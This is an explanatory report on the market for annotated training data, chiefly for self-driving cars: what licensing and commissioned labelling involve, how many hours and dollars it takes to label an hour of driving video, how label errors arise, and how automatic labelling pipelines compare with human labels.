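# Markets for annotated training data: labelling costs, brokers and marketplaces

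## What annotated training data is and how it changes hands

Annotated training data is raw data, such as photographs, video, sound or text, together with the answers that a machine-learning model should learn to give about it. For a self-driving car, the raw data are camera video and laser scans of the street, and the answers mark the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in them. People or programs have to add these answers, a job called annotation or labelling, which is expensive for video. Some AI developers pay firms to label recordings the developers already own, some pay for permission to use a dataset that another organisation built, and some order new data made to their specification. Much of this buying is negotiated privately, and it is less clear whether the trade has produced a working marketplace.

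### One driving scene

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) published *nuScenes*, a set of a thousand driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Their cars carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a spinning laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding objects. Each camera took 12 images a second and the lidar made 20 sweeps a second, so a scene comes to about 1,440 images and 400 point clouds. An image is a grid of colour values and a point cloud is a list of positions in space, so nothing in these files identifies a pedestrian.

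Annotators then labelled two moments from each second of recording, called keyframes. In each keyframe, they drew a 3D box around every object belonging to one of 23 classes and noted details such as whether a pedestrian was standing or sitting. A keyframe holds an average of 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles, so a scene of 40 keyframes needs more than a thousand boxes for those two groups alone.

Supervised learning uses such pairs of data and answers to train a model. The model begins as a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in the sensor data and puts out boxes, at first in the wrong places. A formula measures the gap between these boxes and the annotators' boxes, and the training program shifts the adjustable values slightly to shrink the gap. After many passes over many scenes, the model can place boxes on streets that no annotator has seen. Developers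 check this on labelled scenes they kept out of training. The nuScenes test, for example, counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the labelled centre, from half a metre to four metres. Mistakes in the labels therefore harm both the training and the test.

Training language models also requires human annotation. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) describes people ranking or commenting on a model's output, and companies hiring doctors and lawyers to label specialist material.

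### Kinds of label

A bounding box, the simplest label in common use for driving, is a rectangle around an object in an image, defined by four numbers: two for the centre, one for the length and one for the width. *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) reports that drawing one the traditional way takes about 35 seconds, and that clicking on an object's four outermost points gives nearly the same rectangle in a fifth of the time, or about 7 seconds. *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026) still uses 7 seconds to estimate labelling effort, citing a user study by Jain and Grauman in which the same annotators needed 54 seconds to trace an object's outline.

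A 3D box needs at least seven numbers, three for position, three for size and one for the direction the object faces. The annotator works in a point cloud, where a distant object may appear as only a few points. In nuScenes, a single lidar or radar point on an object is enough to require a box. *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (2026) describes the routine on a commercial labelling platform. The annotator sketches a rough box, tightens it in three flat views taken along the three axes, and then checks the fit against its projection on the camera image. *Weakly Supervised 3D Object Detection from Lidar Point Cloud* (2020) describes much the same steps, so the manual work has changed little. The usual time estimate is 114 seconds a box, based on the 2,051 hours it took to annotate 64,595 objects in SUN RGB-D. That dataset shows indoor scenes, so the estimate is only a rough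 guide for streets.

Segmentation takes even more work because it assigns a class to every pixel in an image or every point in a point cloud. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), annotators spent more than an hour and a half on each finely labelled street image, including checking. A coarse version with imprecise edges took under seven minutes. For *MUSES* (2024), a driving dataset recorded in difficult conditions, annotators spent between 3 hours and 8 hours 40 minutes on each image, and 11,827 hours on all 2,500. Nearly half of that time went to quality control, in which a second person looked for the first annotator's mistakes. Dataset builders limit how much data they label this way. The self-driving company Waymo put boxes throughout its public dataset, but its *Perception* page lists pixel-by-pixel labels for only 100,000 of the more than one million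 camera images.

A track is the set of boxes that follow one object through a video, all sharing the same identity number. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes roughly 12 million lidar boxes in the Waymo dataset, which form about 113,000 tracks, an average of about 106 boxes per object. Annotators don't need to draw every box from scratch, since a labelling tool such as *ARGUSTRACK* (2026) lets them copy the previous frame's boxes, including the identity numbers, and adjust their positions.

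Other tools fill in whole stretches between keyframes. *WildLIFT* (2026), made for drone footage of animals, describes the calculation. If an annotator has fixed the box at frames t₁ and t₂, then for a frame t in between the software computes α = (t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁) and places the centre at (1 − α) times the first position plus α times the second. Four frames into a gap of ten, the box sits four tenths of the way along. The method works while the object moves steadily but fails when it brakes or swerves, so annotators have to place keyframes around such moments. Caesar and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that boxes drawn twice a second held up when interpolated to 10 or 20 frames a second. A track thus takes far less work than its number of boxes suggests, though someone must still check that a cyclist who disappears behind a lorry has the same ID number after reappearing.

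### Three goods

Companies that "buy training data" may be buying quite different things, and the differences decide who can sell what to whom.

In one arrangement, the developer sends its own recordings to a vendor and gets them back with labels. According to *Exigency of Standardization for Annotation Format in Advanced Driving Assist System (ADAS)*, makers of driver-assistance systems used to do this work themselves, but turned to outside vendors as labels grew from simple boxes to segmentation and 3D boxes across several sensors. The vendor sells labour and its management, and normally has no dataset to offer the next customer because the recordings belong to the developer.

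A licence is permission to use an existing dataset on stated terms while the seller keeps ownership. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, find that most licences are non-exclusive, so an owner can license the same data to several customers. This is possible because data is nonrival, meaning that one party's use doesn't leave less for others. The terms also determine how customers can use the data. The licence for nuScenes, a driving dataset, allows anyone to use it for non-commercial research but not to train a commercial product. *PandaSet* (Xiao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) is a smaller driving dataset, with just over a hundred eight-second scenes, and its licence permits commercial use for free.

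Commissioned data is made to order. The buyer writes a specification and pays for any recording or writing as well as the labels. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite video makers who shoot custom footage for AI laboratories and Mercor, which connects laboratories with experts who write specialist material. As in consulting, the buyer usually pays an hourly rate for the expert plus a mark-up for the intermediary. A car maker that needs more data on night driving in snow could similarly pay a fleet operator to record some.

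### The parties to a trade

The data holder, such as a car maker, fleet operator or publisher, owns recordings or has the right to license them. The model developer needs labelled examples. Workers draw the boxes or write the answers, usually following someone else's rules. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) describes the standard arrangement as ordinary annotators following guidelines written by experts.

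An annotation company often acts as an intermediary between workers and developers. It recruits and manages the workers, checks their output and sells the result. Scale AI is the best-known example. A data broker gathers data or rights from several holders and sells or licenses them on, or arranges such deals for a fee. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the broker as a buyer to sellers and a seller to buyers, and adds that two parties can trade without one.

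A marketplace is a platform where many sellers make standing offers to many buyers. Zhang and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any platform that connects buyers and sellers and provides services such as search or a place to negotiate. Their definition includes websites that list datasets and invite visitors to ask for a price quote, which are closer to catalogues under the narrower definition.

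Companies often have several of these roles. Waymo collects driving data, had trained labellers annotate it and uses it to train the cars it builds. Scale AI labels its customers' data and distributes PandaSet from its own site.

### Five tests for a marketplace

In the broad sense, a market exists as soon as buyers and sellers deal with each other. *Markets for data* (Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas, 2020) uses a definition of this kind, which covers long-term private relationships as well as one-off sales. A marketplace is more specific. *Marketplaces, Markets, and Market Design* (Roth, 2018) defines it as the infrastructure, rules and customs through which people exchange information and make transactions, and stresses that it can be a small part of a large market.

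Five features help show whether a marketplace for annotated data has formed: many buyers and sellers, posted prices, standard units, a way to check quality before paying, and repeated trade without custom contracts. A market with all five would be close to a commodity exchange, a stricter standard than Roth sets for marketplaces in general.

A market first needs many buyers and many sellers, because without them there is little to compare. Roth's *What Have We Learned from Market Design?* calls this "thickness", meaning that enough of the possible participants come together ready to deal. A market with a hundred sellers and three large AI laboratories as buyers would have enough sellers but too few buyers. Posted prices, which every buyer can see, let a newcomer learn what a thousand labelled street scenes cost without negotiating. They also let a data holder judge whether its archive is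 worth preparing for sale.

Standard units are harder to establish. In Roth's example, traders in Chicago buy US soft red winter wheat, which is defined precisely enough that they can trade it without looking at it or knowing who is on the other side. Driving labels have no equally settled definitions. A "bicycle" box in nuScenes includes any rider, as Ma and colleagues point out, while Waymo has a separate class for cyclists. Waymo's lidar boxes cover four kinds of object and nuScenes covers 23. The standards association ASAM (2021) calls it a "highly difficult if not impossible task" to share data between organisations that label by different schemes. Its remedy, OpenLABEL, is a common file format with common ways of describing boxes and segmentation. Each company can still import its own list of classes, so two OpenLABEL files may open in the same program but define "bicycle" differently.

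Errors in public datasets show why annotated data needs a quality check. A lidar takes about a tenth of a second per turn, but the labels in each frame refer to one instant. As *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, a box fitted tightly to the laser points can therefore show where a moving car was slightly before or after that instant. A car travelling at 20 metres a second moves two metres in a full tenth of a second. Ma and colleagues relabelled part of PandaSet after finding many "ghosting" boxes that matched no object in the camera images. A buyer would want to know about such errors before buying, but a seller who shows the data in full may have given away what it hoped to sell.

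The remaining test is whether data can be sold without lawyers drafting new terms for each sale, because small sales are not worth making if they must. Koutroumpis and colleagues observe that data licences tend to be long and complicated, and that their terms are hard to define and enforce among many parties.

A market can fail these tests and still do a great deal of business. Labour markets fail several of them, since employers make offers to particular people and care whom they hire, and Roth warns against treating commodity trading as the model for every market. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that data deals are still mostly bilateral and custom-made. Yet Mercor's revenue was running at about $450 million a year in 2025, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI that same year. The lack of a marketplace hurts occasional sellers more. Zhang and colleagues rate data as a low-liquidity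 asset, meaning its owner cannot easily turn it into cash, and attribute this to the lack of a mature market system. A delivery firm with ten thousand hours of dashcam video may well own something valuable, but it cannot know until it finds a buyer and negotiates a price.

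## What it costs to label an hour of driving video

A rough estimate of the labour in an hour of video comes from one multiplication:

hours of work = labelled frames per second × seconds of video × objects per frame × seconds per box × (1 + review share) ÷ 3,600

The review share is the time people spend checking and correcting boxes divided by the time they spend drawing them. The 3,600 seconds in an hour of video cancel the division by 3,600 at the end, leaving frames per second times objects per frame times seconds per box, plus review time.

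Suppose one camera films a busy street for an hour. Annotators label 2 frames a second, find 30 objects in each frame and take 7 seconds to draw each box. They draw 216,000 boxes in 420 hours, or ten and a half 40-hour weeks, before anyone reviews the work. At $0.036 a box, a rate used for human work in a comparison with automatic labelling, the boxes cost about $7,800. Labelling 10 frames a second would take 2,100 hours and cost about $38,900.

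At these rates the buyer pays about $18.50 for an hour of drawing, but workers can receive far less. Nakashima (2018), in *AI's dirty little secret*, interviewed a makeup artist in Venezuela who drew boxes around traffic objects for the labelling company Mighty AI and earned about 50 cents an hour. At that rate, the wages for 420 hours of drawing come to $210. Hours are therefore a more consistent measure than dollars for comparing labelling jobs.

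Thirty objects is a lot for one camera. *CrossLiDAR* (2026), a paper on generating artificial laser scans, reports that nuScenes has 1.4 million boxes in about 40,000 keyframes, or 35 per keyframe, but those objects are all around the car and spread across six cameras. If only five objects were in view, as on a quiet road, the same hour of video would take 70 hours to label.

The labelling rules also change the number. nuScenes requires only one lidar or radar point to label an object, whereas *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a test set recorded from the roadside, leaves out frames in which the target's box holds fewer than 40 laser points. A buyer who adopted the 40-point rule would pay for far fewer distant objects.

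The least certain input is the time per box. In 2019, an Intel employee posting as MaryT_Intel reported in *New Computer Vision Tool Accelerates Annotation of Digital Images and Video* that the company's team had spent about 3,100 hours labelling 769,000 objects, or 14.5 seconds each, twice the figure in the example. The same year, the chip maker NVIDIA reported that its 1,500 labellers handled 20 million objects a month, or about 13,300 each. That is 43 seconds an object in a 160-hour month, though some of that time may have gone on checking or on harder labels than boxes. At NVIDIA's pace, the 216,000 boxes in the example would take 16 people a month.

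### Lidar, segmentation and review

Adding cameras multiplies the work if annotators label each camera separately. With 30 objects in every view, labelling six cameras' footage at 2 frames a second would take 2,520 hours, and labelling footage from the 12 cameras on NVIDIA's 2019 cars would take 5,040. 3D boxes can avoid some of this repetition, because software can project them onto the images once the sensors are aligned, but they take longer to draw.

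The table below applies published labelling times to one hour of recording. It assumes 2 labelled frames a second and, for boxes, 30 objects a frame.

| Label | Time per object or image | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Box in a camera image | 7 seconds | 420 |
| Click on an object's centre in a laser scan | 2.5 seconds | 150 |
| 3D box, with a detection model helping | 30 seconds | 1,800 |
| 3D box, entirely by hand | 114 seconds | 6,840 |
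| Coarse segmentation of one camera | just under 7 minutes | 840 |
| Fine segmentation of one camera, with checking | 1.5 hours | 10,800 |

The centre click is cheap because it records an object's position but not the size of its box. *Weakly Supervised 3D Object Detection from Lidar Point Cloud* had annotators click on objects in a view from above. The clicks missed the true centre by an average of about 0.25 metres along one horizontal axis and 0.75 metres along the other, because a laser scanner records an object's side better than its back. *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* found that a click took 3.7 seconds in a point cloud, compared with 1.5 in a photograph, partly because annotators had to search the cloud for each object.

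Fine segmentation is expensive enough to limit the size of a dataset. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) describes 5,000 finely labelled images, which took more than 7,500 hours to label at more than an hour and a half each. At 2 frames a second, one camera would produce that many images in about 42 minutes.

Labelling a street once in 3D, instead of image by image, greatly reduces this work. Annotators save time on stationary objects, because a building labelled once in 3D keeps its label in every image that shows it. For *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators took about three hours to label a batch of roughly 240 frames this way, an average of 0.75 minutes an image. At that rate, 7,200 images would take 90 hours.

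Review can nearly double the labelling cost. In *MUSES*, an easy image took 90 minutes to label and 90 to check, a review share of 1. The hardest images took 4 hours 50 minutes to label and 3 hours 50 minutes to check, a share of about 0.8. Shares in that range would raise the 420 hours in the example to between 750 and 840. *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* used 16 labellers and 4 checkers for about eight months, which suggests a share of only 0.25. But the labellers also made the corrections, so the true share was higher.

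Some buyers try to save on review by checking a sample and sending back any batch with too many errors. *Manual Data Labeling for Vision-Based Machine Learning and AI*, from Airbus's unit Acubed, argues that this works badly because annotators make more errors towards the end of a run, as their attention fades, and redoing rejected batches makes the run longer. Acubed labels images for aircraft, but its annotators work through long sequences of similar images, as annotators of driving video do.

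### Labelling fewer frames

No developer could label everything its cars record. NVIDIA's *Training AI for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2017) estimated that 100 cars with five cameras each, driving eight hours a day for a working year, would produce more than a million hours of video. At 420 hours of labour for each hour of video, labelling it all would take over 400 million hours and cost about $8 billion. Developers save money by labelling only some of the frames by hand and by choosing which recordings to label.

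The first method is to have people label only keyframes. For *OmniHD-Scenes* (2024), a driving dataset, annotators worked on as few as 5 frames in a sequence of 60. A detection model drew the first boxes in those frames, and people corrected them and gave each object an identity number. Software then interpolated boxes for the other frames, and a second model adjusted them. The software accepted an adjusted box only if its confidence score was high enough and the object's motion looked plausible. Otherwise, it kept the box with the highest score. Labelling one frame in twelve by hand would cut the 420 hours to 35, if nobody had to check or repair the rest.

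In practice, people have to check the software's labels. *Rapid Object Annotation* (2024) timed several ways of labelling the same six videos. Drawing boxes by hand in every frame would have taken about 2 hours 32 minutes, an estimate scaled up from two of the videos. When software tracked the object between labelled frames and the annotator stepped in until every frame had a good label, the work took 32 to 37 minutes, which is four to five times faster. The videos were much simpler than footage of a crowded junction.

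Choosing what to label may save even more. In 2020, NVIDIA described its task as finding the useful 10% among billions of frames. nuScenes consists of a thousand scenes picked by hand from 15 hours of driving for their busy junctions, rare vehicles and dangerous moments, so an hour of it contains more to label than an hour of ordinary driving.

A model can also help choose which frames to label. Greer, Antoniussen and colleagues (2024), in *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning*, tested a method that sends annotators the frames where a detector's predictions are least certain. For each object, the detector assigns a probability pᵢ to every class i. The method measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. On nuScenes, training on high-entropy frames beat training on the same amount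 of randomly chosen data in most cases, and it narrowed the gap between common and rare classes. The paper also cites earlier experiments with reported savings of 17% to 60% in labelling effort.

Those percentages may overstate the saving in money. Greer and colleagues note that some methods of this kind add up the uncertainty over all objects in a frame and so tend to pick crowded frames. Crowded frames take longer to label, and choosing them can reduce the number of frames labelled while hardly changing the number of boxes.

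### How the estimate compares with reported figures

The best-known figure in the trade is 800 human hours of labelling for each hour of driving. People usually credit it to Drive.ai, a self-driving start-up of the 2010s. The industry site Bizety attributes a figure of "up to 800 man hours" to Deepen AI, a labelling-tool company founded in 2017. That figure is a maximum, and Deepen AI has an interest in quoting a high one because it sells faster labelling.

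Still, the total can easily reach 800 hours. In the example, labelling one camera's video at 2 frames a second takes 420 hours, and if review takes the same share of the time as in *MUSES*, the total is about 800. At Intel's 14.5 seconds an object, labelling takes 870 hours before any review. Hand-drawn 3D boxes would take far longer, since 800 hours is enough for only about 25,000 boxes, or three or four in each frame at 2 frames a second. The 800-hour figure means little unless whoever quotes it also states the kind of label and the number of frames.

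Estimates of the work needed to label nuScenes differ widely, even though the number of boxes is known. The dataset has 1.4 million boxes for 5.5 hours of driving, or about 250,000 boxes an hour. Greer and colleagues calculated how much of it one person could label in a 40-hour week at four published speeds. The share was 0.09% without help from software, which corresponds to 114 seconds a box, 0.34% with a detector's help, and 6.86% with the fastest tool. Labelling the whole dataset would therefore take about 44,000 hours at the slowest speed and under 600 at the fastest. That is a little over 100 to roughly 8,000 hours of work for each hour of driving.

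The fastest speed is about 1.5 seconds a box, which is hardly possible unless software fills in most of the boxes. For their experiment, Greer and colleagues averaged the four speeds and assumed a labelling rate of 2.52% a week, or about 290 hours of work for each hour of driving. The fastest tool raises that average considerably, so a buyer should treat the 290 hours as optimistic.

Drawing all 12 million lidar boxes in the Waymo dataset by hand, at 114 seconds each, would take 380,000 hours. The dataset covers about as much driving time as nuScenes but is labelled ten times a second instead of twice. Copying or interpolation can supply most of the extra boxes at little cost.

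Buyers can use the labels for years. *CrossLiDAR*, published in November 2026, still uses nuScenes and the Waymo dataset, which date from 2019.

### Why streets cost more than photographs

Tagging a photograph can be as simple as saying whether it shows a dog. At three seconds each, one person could tag 7,200 photographs in six hours. An hour of street video at 2 frames a second also contains 7,200 images, but labelling them takes 420 hours in the example because each image needs 30 answers and each answer has to include a precise position.

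Rare events add to the cost. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the least common. Labelling more ordinary traffic does little to fix this imbalance. Greer and colleagues give the example of a fleet that keeps recording the same five o'clock motorway traffic jam. Developers have to record and search many hours of video to find an animal on the road or a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, and these cases are often the most important for safety.

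Greer and colleagues also cite a German study that estimated the cost of the labelling needed to prove statistically that a car's perception is reliable. The estimates ranged from 1.16 trillion to 51,800 trillion euros, and the highest was 14,800 times Germany's gross domestic product. No company would pay that much, so the study is better read as an argument against trying to prove safety by labelling alone.

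Besides the tracking of moving objects, a buyer of street recordings pays for engineering to synchronise the sensors and locate them precisely, before annotation starts. In nuScenes, each camera is triggered when the lidar beam passes the centre of its view, but some lidar sweeps have no matching image because the lidar makes more sweeps than the cameras take images. nuScenes also located its cars to within 10 centimetres using a detailed map of laser points.

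Labels from other sources often can't replace labels made for the task. Nakashima describes how the researcher Timnit Gebru tried to teach a model to recognise parked cars in Google Street View. She began with Craigslist photographs that owners had labelled when listing their cars for sale, but these looked too different from the street images, and the model failed. She eventually paid car-trade experts $35,000 to label her data.

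Safety also raises the standard of accuracy. Mobility Engineering's *Training Data-Hungry AI Algorithms*, which draws on the labelling company understand.ai, gives 2 to 4 pixels as the usual tolerance for the edge of a box. It also describes a project so large that, even with 95% of the labelling automated, people would have to label 396 million objects, which would take 770,000 hours at 7 seconds each. For nuPlan, a dataset of 1,800 driving hours, the self-driving company Motional had software produce all the labels.

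### What wrong boxes cost the buyer

A buyer can pay for careful labelling and still receive boxes in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* measured one cause, the mismatch in time between laser points and labels. It examined ten driving sequences from each of Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private dataset.

For each moving object, a program searched for a better path than the one in the original labels. It started from the original boxes, left their sizes alone and tried small changes to position, direction, speed, acceleration and rate of turn. It scored each attempt in three ways:

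- **Motion.** The object should move from frame to frame like a real vehicle, with a steady acceleration and rate of turn.
- **Fit.** The laser points should lie inside the box and close to one of its faces. Before testing this, the program shifts each point to where it would have been at the moment of the label. If the laser hit a car moving at 20 metres a second 30 milliseconds late, the point moves back 0.6 metres.
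- **Distance.** A small penalty stops the box from sliding towards the recording car. The laser reaches only the near sides of an object, so the rest of the box should extend away from the scanner.

Some original boxes were as much as 2.5 metres from the corrected ones. The corrected boxes held 17.5% more of the shifted laser points in Argoverse 2, 30.5% more in MAN TruckScenes and 28% more in the private data. These figures cover only objects moving at 3 metres a second or faster.

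The gain in points is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program was searching for boxes that hold more points. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence. In Argoverse 2, the scanner records points up to a tenth of a second after the label's timestamp, and the original boxes tend to sit too far forward. In the other two datasets, the scanner passes over most of the traffic before that time, and the boxes tend to sit too far back. The errors run mainly along the direction of travel and grow with speed, as they would if timing were the cause. They don't depend on how far away the car is.

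The size of the problem in ordinary traffic is less clear, because the Argoverse 2 sequences were the ten with the fastest-moving objects and thirty sequences are a small part of the three datasets.

The researchers tested the effect of such errors by adding random errors of the same size to the Argoverse 2 test labels and re-scoring a published detector, VoxelNeXt. Its average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without false alarms, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. That drop of 4.5 points is almost twice VoxelNeXt's original lead over FSD, an earlier leading detector that scored 28.2 on the original labels, so a buyer who compares models on badly placed boxes could choose the wrong one. The researchers did not retrain a detector on corrected labels, so they did not measure the harm to training.

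Extra review is unlikely to catch this kind of mistake, because a box that fits snugly around the laser points looks right to a second annotator following the same instructions. Keyframes can spread the mistake, since software that interpolates between two misplaced boxes misplaces every box in between. If the buyer finds the mistake after delivery and has people redraw the boxes, it pays for the work twice.

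A correction program like the one in the study takes less labour, but it needs the exact time the laser recorded each point. Most of the driving datasets the researchers considered don't include those times. Without them, a buyer would find it very hard even to tell whether the boxes are wrong, however many hours went into drawing them.

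## How automatic labelling changes the cost

An automatic labelling model can use information and computing power that a model in the car can't, because it runs in a data centre after the drive. It can be far larger than a car's computer allows, and it can use frames recorded after the moment it is labelling. Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021) gives the example of a truck visible only from behind. Its length is a guess until the recording car overtakes it, and offline software can then correct the earlier boxes. A smaller model for the car then learns from the finished labels.

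### From recording to labels

*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a pipeline built at Waymo. A detector first draws boxes around the objects in each frame. It merges the laser points from five sweeps, correcting for the car's own movement, and runs on ten copies of the scene, each rotated by a different angle. A tracker then joins the boxes into tracks and collects all the laser points for each object.

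Next, a simple classifier uses the whole track to determine whether the object is moving, and is correct for more than 99% of vehicles. For a parked van, the pipeline combines the points from every frame. Each sweep records the van from a slightly different angle, so the combined points cover more of it than any single sweep. Because the van stays still, one box works for every frame. A moving object needs a new box in each frame, which a neural network fits using the frames just before and after. On Waymo's data, average precision for vehicles was 74.6 for a detector using one sweep, 79.7 for the five-sweep version and 84.5 for the full pipeline.

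Later frames are especially useful when an object passes out of sight. A tracker in a car has to guess where a cyclist behind a lorry has gone, and it can't revise the guess afterwards. Ahuja, Sudhakar and colleagues (2026), in *MotionSync*, a pipeline from the chip maker Qualcomm, work backwards from the last frame of the recording and correct each position in turn:

corrected position = tracker's position + A × (corrected next position − predicted next position)

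The program corrects each box by multiplying the error in the tracker's next-frame prediction by a factor A, which depends on how uncertain the tracker was. Suppose the tracker predicted that a cyclist would be 12 metres along the road in the next frame, the estimate using later frames is 11 metres, and A is 0.8. The program then moves the current box back by 0.8 metres. It also fills gaps in tracks, but discards any filling that implies an impossible acceleration, because a wrong box costs more to repair than a missing one. On the KITTI driving benchmark, the pipeline left 61 breaks in tracks, compared with 438 for the tracker it builds on.

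People fix the errors that remain after automatic labelling, and Ahuja and colleagues note that the worst few percent of tracks determine the cost. Setting a budget for human checks can also limit this work. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to choose which objects people check, and gives the cost of checking, for example, 1% or 10% of all objects.

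The automatic labels then train the model that runs in the car. Qi and colleagues trained their pipeline on human labels for 79 driving sequences and used it to label another 719. A small real-time detector scored 64.3 when trained on the 79 sequences alone, 70.0 with the automatic labels added, and 71.2 with human labels for all the sequences. Replacing nine tenths of the human labels with automatic ones therefore lowered the score by 1.2 points.

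Ahuja and colleagues found a larger loss on Waymo data with three object classes. Their detector scored 67.4 with all the human labels, 65.3 with a quarter of them plus automatic labels, and 62.4 with a tenth plus automatic labels. Without the backward correction, the score with a tenth fell to 59.1, so errors in automatic labels carry over into the model trained on them.

Automatic boxes can come close to human accuracy. When three experienced labellers relabelled five Waymo sequences, they averaged 86.5 against the published labels, and the automatic boxes scored 85.4. Under a stricter test, the gap grew to 3.6 points (60.5 to 56.9), mostly because the automatic boxes had the wrong height. Five sequences are a small sample, and the comparison covers only vehicles.

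### Labels from a text prompt

The Waymo and Qualcomm pipelines start from human labels of similar streets. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues tested whether a developer could do without human labels. They work at Voxel51, which sells software for managing and labelling image data, so the company has an interest in the answer.

The researchers used vision-language models, which are trained on images paired with text and can search a picture for objects listed in a prompt. They prompted the models with the dataset's classes, such as "car" and "traffic light". The models drew a box around each match with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the researchers kept boxes above a threshold. They then trained one set of small detectors on these labels and an identical set on human labels, and tested both on images that people had labelled.

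The study used four datasets. VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, with 20 and 80 classes respectively. LVIS has 1,203 classes, many of them rare, and BDD has 10 classes and 70,000 training images taken from cars. Together, the training sets contain about 3.4 million human-drawn boxes. Drawing them would take 6,703 hours at 7 seconds a box and cost about $124,000 at Amazon's price of $0.036 a box. One rented graphics processor labelled all the images in 1.27 hours for $1.18, roughly 1/5,000 of the time and 1/100,000 of the cost.

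The comparison makes the software look cheaper than it is. The $1.18 covers a single run with settings the researchers had already chosen, but they trained 445 detectors during the study to compare settings and models. It also excludes the cost of any checking.

Automatic labels lowered scores only slightly on everyday photographs. With them, the smallest detector scored 71.5 on VOC and 46.0 on COCO, compared with 75.6 and 49.6 with human labels. On the driving images, it scored 27.1 with automatic labels, compared with 43.4 with human labels.

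Missing boxes explain much of that gap. In BDD, the labelling model found only a quarter of the objects that people had labelled, although four fifths of the boxes it drew were correct. It tended to miss small or partly hidden objects in heavy traffic. The detector trained on its labels scored zero for riders and motorcycles, while the one trained on human labels scored 31 and 32. Griffin and colleagues suggest that fuller descriptions in the prompt could recover some of these objects. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.8 made about 95% of the boxes correct, but they then covered only 1.5% of the objects.

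A buyer who wanted complete labels for BDD would still have to pay people to draw about 960,000 of its 1.29 million boxes. At $0.036 each, those would cost about $34,700, a quarter less than the $46,300 for labelling everything by hand, and someone would still have to check the 400,000 automatic boxes. Another model in the study found half the objects, but more than half of its boxes were wrong. These labelling models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may miss fewer objects.

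A developer can also spend some of the saving on a larger detector. On VOC, a detector nearly four times the size of the smallest one scored 76.8 with automatic labels, slightly better than the smallest one did with human labels. But the larger detector took twice as long to process each image, which is a drawback in a car.

### Boxes in three dimensions

Tests of 3D boxes usually measure overlap, which is the volume two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. A box of the right size for a 4.5-metre car can sit up to 1.5 metres too far forward and still reach an overlap of 0.5, but only about 0.8 metres too far forward if it has to reach 0.7.

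*OpenBox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) produces 3D boxes without human labels, starting from camera images. General-purpose image models find each object and trace its outline, and the program collects the laser points that fall inside it. Some of these points belong to a wall or guardrail behind the object, so the program compares them with clusters of points in space and keeps only the clusters that match. If a box is much too small because part of a car is hidden, the program enlarges it to a typical size for that class, which the researchers obtained from ChatGPT.

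On Waymo's data, a detector trained on these boxes scored 66.9 for vehicles at an overlap threshold of 0.5, compared with 93.3 for one trained on human labels. The often-quoted figure of 70.5 covers only the area in view of the cameras. For cyclists, even at a looser threshold of 0.3, the detector scored 21.0, compared with 58.8 with human labels.

A drone overhead can detect vehicles that a car's own sensors miss. In *Drones as Annotators*, Zhu, Wang and Feng (2026) flew a drone 400 feet above a junction while a car with a lidar drove through it. The drone supplies a rough box for each vehicle. A program then works out which laser points belong to that vehicle, refits the box to them, and repeats both steps up to 15 times. The finished boxes scored 87.9 against manual labels at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and 42.2 at 0.7. At the 0.5 threshold, one detector scored 73.5 when trained on these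 boxes and 83.4 when trained on manual labels.

The researchers also checked the human labels against one vehicle at the junction with known dimensions and an accurately measured position. The manual boxes were off by 0.24 metres on average and the automatic ones by 0.41 metres. The manual labels had gone through three rounds of review, so ordinary purchased labels may be less accurate. The study covers vehicles at a single site, and few fleets could send a drone on every drive.

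Software can also give human labellers a better starting point. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (Chen, Khaitan and Djuric, 2026) describes a method from the self-driving company Aurora. A vision-language model receives up to ten pictures of a vehicle, identifies its make, model and generation, and supplies the factory dimensions. Those dimensions set the size of the box that a person then adjusts.

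The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 98.1% of vehicles correctly, and its length estimates were off by 0.26 metres on average. A simple rule that used typical sizes for sedans, vans and other types was off by 0.30 metres, so the average gain is small. The gain is larger for half-hidden vehicles. In one case, the lidar had recorded only the rear half of a Volvo, and the human label was 0.62 metres too short. The paper argues that better starting boxes will save labellers' time, but it doesn't measure the saving.

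The table compares detectors trained on human labels with detectors trained wholly or partly on automatic ones. The tests differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and test | Share of human labels kept | Score with all human labels | Score with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, vehicles | 10% | 71.2 | 70.0 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, three classes | 25% | 67.4 | 65.3 |
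| Griffin and colleagues, everyday photographs (VOC) | None | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| Griffin and colleagues, driving images (BDD) | None | 43.4 | 27.1 |
| Lee and colleagues, vehicles, overlap 0.7 | None | 75.7 | 39.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues, vehicles, overlap 0.7 | None | 41.2 | 20.9 |

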